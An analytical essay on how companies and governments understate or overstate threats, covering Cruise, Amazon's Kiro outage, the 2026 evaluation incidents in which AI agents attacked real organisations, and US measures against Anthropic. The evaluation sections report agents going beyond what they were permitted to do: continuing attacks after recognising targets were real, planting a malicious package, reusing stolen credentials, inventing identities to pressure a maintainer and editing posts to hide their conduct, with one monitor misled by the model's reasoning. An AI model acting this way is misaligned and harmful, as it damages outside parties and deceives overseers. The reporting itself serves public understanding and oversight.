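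The copy sent to NHTSA and the open discussion with the city's agencies make it unlikely that Cruise planned to deceive every regulator. But Cruise's leaders admitted that they never told journalists about the dragging, and said they thought they owed the media less than they owed regulators. Judged by what the company knew, this was threat deflation by omission, because by the morning of 3 October its leaders knew that their car had dragged a badly injured woman and still let the public go on believing that the car's only part in the accident was an unavoidable collision.

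The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators for its report, and it could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Smith (2024) points out that GM was also the firm's client, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise then stopped its driverless service in every city, and that its chief executive and other senior managers left. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, Smart Cities Dive reported. During 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to settle the utilities commission's case and $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports. In November it agreed to pay another $500,000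 in a deal with the Justice Department and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That report, sent to NHTSA the day after the crash, left out the dragging. The admission went further than what the law firm Cruise hired had found.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small penalty compared with losing the permit. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition.

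### Amazon blames the user

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to part of Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes by itself, and that it had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error" and said the involvement of AI was a coincidence. It said the engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change.

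Amazon reasonably argued that the outage was small. It said the interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. Readers who remembered the huge Amazon outage of October 2025, which had a different cause, could easily have imagined that an AI agent had caused another on that scale.

Amazon's case on the cause is weaker. It blamed "user error, not AI error," but the outage required both the excessive permissions and Kiro's decision to delete a working environment. Either narrower permissions or a better plan from Kiro would have prevented the outage that day.

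Amazon's comparison with manual changes showed only that a person could have made the same mistake, because Amazon did not publish how often engineers or agents make it. Suppose an experienced engineer with those permissions would delete a live environment once in 10,000 such repairs, and an agent would do it once in 500. The permissions would be equally wrong in both cases, but they would be twenty times as dangerous with the agent. If the two rates were about the same, Amazon would be right that the choice of tool hardly mattered.

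After the outage, Amazon began requiring a second person to review changes to live systems before they were made. This requirement fits Amazon's explanation because it limits what any user can do. It would also be a sensible precaution for a company that had stopped trusting its agent's decisions, so it does not show which explanation is right.

Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and an engineer's mistake with permissions hurts its business less than a reputation for agents that delete things. The Financial Times's sources may have had grievances, but Amazon did not need to rely on them because it had the records of what Kiro did. If the newspaper described Kiro's choice correctly, Amazon deflated the threat by using the word "coincidence", because the agent's decision helped cause the outage.

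### Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began because of OpenAI's disclosure. All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to measure how well their models can hack.

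In each test Claude had to retrieve a hidden flag from a simulated system. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact the test machines were connected to the internet, and Claude attacked real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the company's system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
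- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

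Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", Irregular. It listed checks that either company could have made, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It called the incidents mainly a "harness and operational failure" and only to a lesser degree a failure of the models' alignment. The harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test, and alignment concerns how the model itself behaves. This diagnosis was more favourable to Anthropic than the rest of its account, because it placed most of the fault in the test and little in the product the company sells.

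TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* quotes Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, who called the disclosure "quite an unimpressive marketing move" meant to share in the attention OpenAI was getting. He also argued that new models were "getting dumber" because of poor training data, but the results of hacking tests in 2026 contradict this.

As an explanation of why Anthropic disclosed anything, marketing is not very convincing. Anthropic told customers, regulators and possible plaintiffs that its models had broken into three organisations. The two that it had managed to reach had not noticed, so it might have avoided publicity by saying nothing. But Kolochenko's charge fits the end of the post better. There Anthropic listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, and all four flattered Anthropic:

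- It had found the incidents through a "proactive review".
- Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw.
- The failure was mainly operational.
- Its newest model had stopped on realising that the target was real.

The second difference has held up, but the first needs qualifying because the review started two days after OpenAI's admission. Representative Casar's office wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later withdrew or weakened its claims about the other two differences.

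Some press coverage erred in the opposite direction. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, wrote that the models "broke free from the sandbox", although the same article reported that a misunderstanding had left them with internet access. Using an open connection takes far less skill than breaking out of a sealed environment, so the wording inflated what Claude had done.

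### Meta and Irregular

Meta followed with its own disclosure on 5 August. One of its models had hacked another company during a test after an error by Meta's testing partner gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Meta said it had learned of the incident from Irregular and would publish "a full retrospective" once it had all the facts. The admission came one day after Meta launched its Muse Code product, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

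Meta disclosed much less than Anthropic. News reports identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but the AI Incident Database records that Meta had not publicly confirmed this or given a fuller account of what happened inside the affected company. A contractor's error explained how the model got online, but Meta's statement did not explain why the model then attacked someone. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) addressed this omission with questions about Meta's own containment and monitoring, and about how the company decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test.

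Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio thought it suspicious that several companies had found the same problem at once. He told Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, that either it was a stunt or they hadn't been paying enough attention. The discoveries came close together because the companies shared a testing firm, Irregular, and OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. There is good evidence for inattention, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the attacks when they happened.

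OpenAI's models were involved in three incidents that summer, and news stories often conflated them. Only one involved Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 4 August, together with an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and stated that both were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

| Developer | Incident | Who ran the test | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
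| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | They broke through its network controls |
| OpenAI | Attack on one real website | Irregular | A connection left open by mistake |
| OpenAI | Two unauthorised actions by GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | AISI gave them access on purpose |
| Anthropic | Three incidents disclosed in July, and a fourth in September | Irregular | A connection left open by mistake |
| Anthropic | Seventeen unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 | AISI | AISI gave them access on purpose |
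| Meta | Attack on one company | Irregular | A connection left open by mistake |

Irregular first said there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", as quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Later in August it published a longer answer, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in which it explained that its engineers had picked a company name they thought was fictional and had missed a little-known real website with a matching address. Models from several customers then attacked that site. Irregular said such incidents had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that the site was so poorly secured that the attacks revealed nothing notable about any particular model.

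Irregular also said that all the public disclosures concerned "the same underlying issue" and were "not materially separate incidents". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". It also reports that Irregular never gave the total number of incidents. Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic had reported that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The matching name can explain the attack on that one website, but it has nothing to do with the malicious package or with the company that the research model found by scanning thousands of others.

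The Record also wrote that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the third parties. Irregular's post says twice that it had, though Irregular may have added this later. Irregular gave no dates and did not name its customers. Its assurance that there was no evidence of a breach covered only the customers' systems, not those of the companies the models had attacked.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the simulations had in common. A model that quickly finds its simulated target has little reason to look elsewhere, and a model in a sealed simulation cannot reach anything outside it. Including many runs of either kind makes the rate look low. A rate based only on runs in which the model had internet access and was stuck would be more useful, but Irregular did not publish one.

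### Does "misconfiguration" explain the attacks?

A misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models internet access. They could not have reached those organisations from a sealed environment, as the company has maintained in every later account. But internet access alone doesn't explain why the models didn't leave those organisations' systems alone. In July Anthropic said Claude had believed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, and called this "arguably reasonable" because Claude had been told so in the prompt.

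This view has considerable merit. The instructions were to attack a system and did not specify which systems were off limits, and hacking tests often contain realistic details. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* took a similar view even after Anthropic had changed its mind, calling the incidents a problem in the "evaluation supply chain". O'Brien's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (2026) also attributes the summer's breakouts to flawed tests rather than rogue models.

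The July post already contained evidence against it. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

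An AISI test from that same week offers some evidence on the second step, because nobody told the models they were offline. AISI had not planned to study this question. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks to attack and named some systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet.

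In 10 of the 122 runs, or 8 percent, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Its totals for each model imply that the behaviour was concentrated in one of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 percent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 percent |

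In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior".

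Anthropic's July explanation cannot apply to this case, because no prompt had told Mythos 5 that it lacked internet access. Internet access alone does not explain the behaviour either, since all 122 runs had it and most went as intended. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also stressed that the agents had not broken out of anything.

But AISI's test does not rule out faults in the set-up. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. AISI considers this only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also could not tell when the agents understood that their actions were real, and describes its evidence on this as mixed.

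The 8 percent rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the models ran without their usual filters on hard hacking tasks. The ten runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online. Every run had internet access, so the test cannot show how much that access contributed.

AISI is an interested party too, as a government body whose budget depends on people believing that AI needs testing. Its wording made an accident sound like a successful inspection. It called the agents' behaviour "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and said it had found this behaviour "in a controlled evaluation". But the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, and general security monitoring caught them on 28 July. In the rest of the report, AISI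 was much franker than Irregular. It named the models, counted the actions and admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

### Anthropic withdraws its explanation

Anthropic changed its diagnosis in two steps. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still described a failure of operational security but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September Anthropic published a full assessment and admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements about its beliefs.

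| Subject | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, the earliest in April | Four, the earliest in January |
| Main cause | Closer to an operational failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness, in an environment that should have been sealed |
| Claude's belief that its targets were simulated | Arguably reasonable | Biased, given considerable evidence to the contrary |
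| The research model's decision to stop | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck |
| Damage by Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of data | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

Anthropic based the new diagnosis partly on experiments in which it restarted each model from a chosen point in its record, after editing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

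The same method gave different results for the other models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that clear limits in the original prompt might have prevented some of the harm. The research model, whose restraint Anthropic had praised in July, continued its attack in most of the reruns.

So the misconfiguration was a necessary part of the cause, and the badly written instructions were probably a large part of the rest for Opus 4.7. They explain much less of what Mythos 5 did. Irregular's statement that the incident revealed nothing notable about any model's behaviour may be true of the website with the matching name, but it is not true of the incidents as a whole. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for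 two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about interpreting their 30 percent figure.

Anthropic's July account was deflation, though milder than Cruise's. The company published most of the damaging facts, hedged its diagnosis and said its analysis was limited because it needed to disclose quickly. But it accepted reassuring evidence too easily, even though it had already reported when it released Mythos 5 that models do not always write down everything that influences them. One of its automated monitors later made the same mistake, classifying the Mythos 5 incident as harmless because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

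It is less clear why the July post did not mention the deleted records. Anthropic had called the Opus 4.7 case the most serious of the three, and deleting a company's data is worse than reading it. Anthropic's staff may not have noticed the deletion in the week between starting the review and publishing, but if they had, the omission would resemble Cruise's.

The September correction did Anthropic some harm, since customers learned from it that a model the company had released was reckless. It also served one of the company's aims, because Anthropic cited the difficulty of such assessments as a reason to support coordinated limits on the pace of AI development. Outside scrutiny helped produce the correction. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR, before METR's investigation had begun.

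Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or to conceal evidence of its actions. This claim covers only the four incidents in Irregular's tests. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 offered to work with other agents and disguised its earlier posts. Anthropic disclosed that it had left that test out and planned to assess it later.

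## When officials declare a security threat: the measures against Anthropic

A company that plays down its own failure can mislead people, but officials can also order people to act on their version of events. In 2026 the US government twice used national security powers against Anthropic. In March the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models so tightly that the company switched them off for everyone.

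### The two limits

Anthropic challenged the March decision in two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a top-secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick and attack targets by itself.

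In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

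The Department had a legitimate interest in not letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out. It also buys AI from Anthropic's competitors, and punishing one company in public would discourage the others from setting limits of their own. Anthropic estimated that the measures the government took after its refusal could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, although a high estimate also helped its lawsuit. But Anthropic's reputation for caution is part of what it sells, and giving in would have damaged that reputation.

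### The designation as a securitizing move

On 27 February President Trump posted that Anthropic was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced the designation. The two men were among the most senior officials in the government, and they said that the lives of troops and the security of the nation had to be protected.

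Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the detailed case afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day.

Hegseth used two laws, from 2010 and 2018, that let the government exclude a supplier to protect national security, rather than just buying from another company, as is usual when a supplier is unsuitable. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, identified only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025. Hegseth's post went further than either law, barring anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

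Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the designation took effect without a vote in Congress. It still depended on several audiences:

| Audience | What the government needed from it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | To stop using Claude | Many complied within days, citing Trump's order |
| Contractors and other customers | To cut their ties | Contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns |
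| Congress | To raise no objection | Committees received six identical letters and did not ask for more information |
| Courts | To uphold the measures | They disagreed |

The agencies' compliance is weak evidence that the government had persuaded them Anthropic was dangerous, since officials could remove Claude just because the president had ordered it. The order changed what agencies could do without necessarily changing what anyone thought, a distinction Vuori draws.

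The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos Preview, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. An agency can use a distrusted supplier's tool to defend itself, but it would not normally seek a closer relationship with a company it suspected of sabotage.

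### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the evidence for the designation was thin and that its most alarming part was wrong. Anthropic had submitted uncontested evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. A new version would have to pass the Department's tests before use.

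The government's explanation also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he described only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. By the summer the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied instead on its loss of trust in the company. The Department had been checking Anthropic's existing software for malicious changes, but the government did not claim to have found any.

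Lin concluded that the measures were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In his memo, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused its terms without public criticism. But its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the risk, so the refusal alone could not explain the designation.

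Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and had ignored safeguards in the 2010 law. The Department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael had written it himself while negotiating with the company. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and his letters did not mention any. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but said that even the greatest deference could not justify a designation that lacked any concrete reason to expect sabotage. However, she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

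### The appeals ruling

Challenges under the 2018 law go to a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation made under that law while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during an active conflict, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, in the conservative magazine National Review, objected that the order did not endorse the designation. The objection was right,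 because the court had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful.

The government won in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the law. The two courts applied different definitions. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function.

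Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the rest of the opinion. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that motive did not matter. The majority answered the point about access to installed models by saying that the Department could not keep using the same version forever and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of every new one.

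| Question | California court, August | Appeals court majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| What did Claude's past refusals show? | Little: they arose because a health agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem | Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested |
| What did Anthropic's questions about a military operation show? | Little: it took no action to stop the operation and later said it had no objection | The Department could not be certain that Claude would perform when needed |
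| Why did the government exclude Anthropic? | To punish it for public criticism | Because it refused an essential contract term |
| Did the government have to try milder measures? | It had to consider them, and the record contained no sign that it had | It could make "a clean break" to avoid delay and uncertainty |

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

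CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raised a similar objection on behalf of technology companies, which could face similar measures. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argued that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower meaning.

The two rulings are compatible. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. One designation is therefore void and the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

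### How dangerous was Anthropic?

The first of the government's two claims, that Anthropic might disable or corrupt Claude during a military operation, inflated the threat. To reach it, Michael's memo had to assume that the company had access to installed models, that it would endanger American troops over a contract dispute, and that the Department's tests would miss any hidden change. Assuming the worst on several unrelated questions is one of Kaufmann's marks of threat inflation. The Department could also have easily checked the assumption about access by asking Anthropic or the contractors who ran the systems.

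The second claim was that a future version of Claude might refuse work the Department considered lawful and necessary. This is plausible because Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some requests, and Lawfare saw a real concern about reliability even while criticising the designation. But it is a reason to choose another product for certain jobs, and Amodei had offered to help the Department switch. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover subcontractors' use of Claude. Lin pointed out that those rules do cover subcontractors, and that Michael had never raised the problem in his memo.

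The September ruling therefore adds little to the evidence of danger. The majority asked whether Hegseth had stayed within a broadly worded law, and let him judge how much risk to accept. A court that defers in this way will uphold many designations based on weak evidence as well as those based on strong evidence.

### The June export controls

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic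 could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

The government cited national security as its reason. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted that the government had not made the order public, which left Anthropic as the main source for its contents. The government was apparently concerned that people could get round the models' safeguards, but it published no test results that would let outsiders judge how easily they could do so or how much harm might follow.

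Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic objected to how the government had handled the matter. The company did not dispute that governments need the power to block unsafe releases, but EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes it as wanting that power to be part of a process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in objecting because it was losing sales of its newest product, but the evidence it was asking for could have counted against it.

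Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Without published evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had fixed a serious weakness or the government had overestimated a minor one. The general fear was reasonable, since Anthropic itself had said in April that models of this class were dangerous without good safeguards. Export law let the government act quickly but was a poor remedy, because it restricts access by nationality, and an American criminal who bypassed the safeguards could do as much damage as a foreign one.

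Anthropic's lawsuit over the March designation made Michael's memo public, which allowed a judge to compare it with his later statements. The June order required only that Anthropic comply, and it seems to have ended before any court tested the reasons for it. The two measures also rested on nearly opposite complaints. The Defense Department feared that Claude would refuse too many requests, while the Commerce Department feared that users could get it to answer requests it should refuse. Both complaints can be true of the same model, but neither supports the other.

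### Sacks's charge of fear-mongering

Officials in the same administration had earlier accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, published an essay about his fear of where the technology was heading. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

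Amodei answered that California's SB 53, a safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. This weakens the charge, because a company trying to crush startups would not choose a law that exempts them. It does not entirely refute the charge, because the law still binds Anthropic's large competitors, and a company that already publishes safety plans may find the rules cheaper to follow than its rivals do.

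Sacks had interests too. He had come to the White House from venture capital, which profits when startups face few rules, and the administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Whether Anthropic exaggerated depends on the warning, as its statements about GTG-1002 and Mythos Preview show.

### The race with China

The administration argued more broadly that safety rules would help China. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that described AI as a race with America's adversaries and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

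This argument inflates one threat and deflates another unless its supporters show how much a particular rule would slow American companies. A law that halted training for a year could change who leads the AI race, but SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which takes staff time but very little of the computing power that the race depends on. Someone who cites China against both laws in the same terms has not considered how much either would slow American companies.

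It also helps to check whether speakers accept the argument when it is inconvenient. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China in the same month that he issued his order against state laws. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. They may be right, but they are weighing the benefits and drawbacks of a specific policy, and the general appeal to a race discourages people from weighing safety rules in the same way.

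Anthropic also cites the rivalry, as it did when it urged Congress to keep the chip controls. Speakers can cite the rivalry to support almost any policy they already prefer, so the useful evidence is about the policy's effects.

### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Record, the report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. It found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

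The named companies are good evidence that American businesses use the models, but not that the models have harmed them. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to send any data to China. It could still inherit weaknesses or biases from the model's training, and these can be hard to find. Showing that this has happened would require tests of particular models or a documented incident. The warning about removal is easier to accept, because software that many other systems depend on is slow to replace, whoever made it.

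The chairmen proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. American developers who sell closed models would face somewhat less low-priced competition, and those who make open ones might also receive public support. Startups that now save money by using Chinese models would pay more if they wanted federal work. The chairmen gain standing from leading on a threat from China, since few American politicians want to look soft on the subject.

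The main argument against such restrictions is that they could take away tools needed for defence. It came up in July, when Hugging Face needed an open Chinese model to investigate its break-in and Nvidia campaigned against blanket restrictions on open models. The chairmen's proposals partly address this objection, since they apply only to Chinese models, leave most private companies free to choose, and would support American replacements. But until a replacement is as good and as cheap, a contractor forced to give up its Chinese model could still lose a tool it needs.

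The proposed bar is also easier to judge than the action against Anthropic, because it would apply to a whole class of products and Congress could ask for test results before adopting it. Hegseth announced his decision about one company three days before his department wrote down its reasons.

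## Are extinction warnings a sales pitch?

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Critics of the whole industry make the broader charge that AI companies warn of human extinction to make their products look powerful. That charge gained force in 2026, when people at several companies issued a series of grave warnings while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

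### The warnings of 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft of its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares. The warnings came over the next five months.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow that progress. The letter does not mention extinction. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

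On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

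Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people behaves as intended.

Amodei published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination. He did not propose to stop training models. In its prospectus, made public on 26 October, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to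 humanity".

### How fear could sell a product

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the case most directly in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end civilisation. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He accepts that the danger may be real and that the speakers may not intend to advertise, so Coxon's insistence that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" does not answer Serazio's argument.

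In most moral panics, outsiders spread alarm about a group they despise. Luccioni and LaCroix argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) that the panic about AI is inverted, because the industry's leaders spread alarm about their own product. They add that the alarm makes many different technologies look like one independent being, which hides the people responsible for each. Protesters who attack "AI" as a single enemy reinforce this image, a point close to Vinsel's idea of criti-hype.

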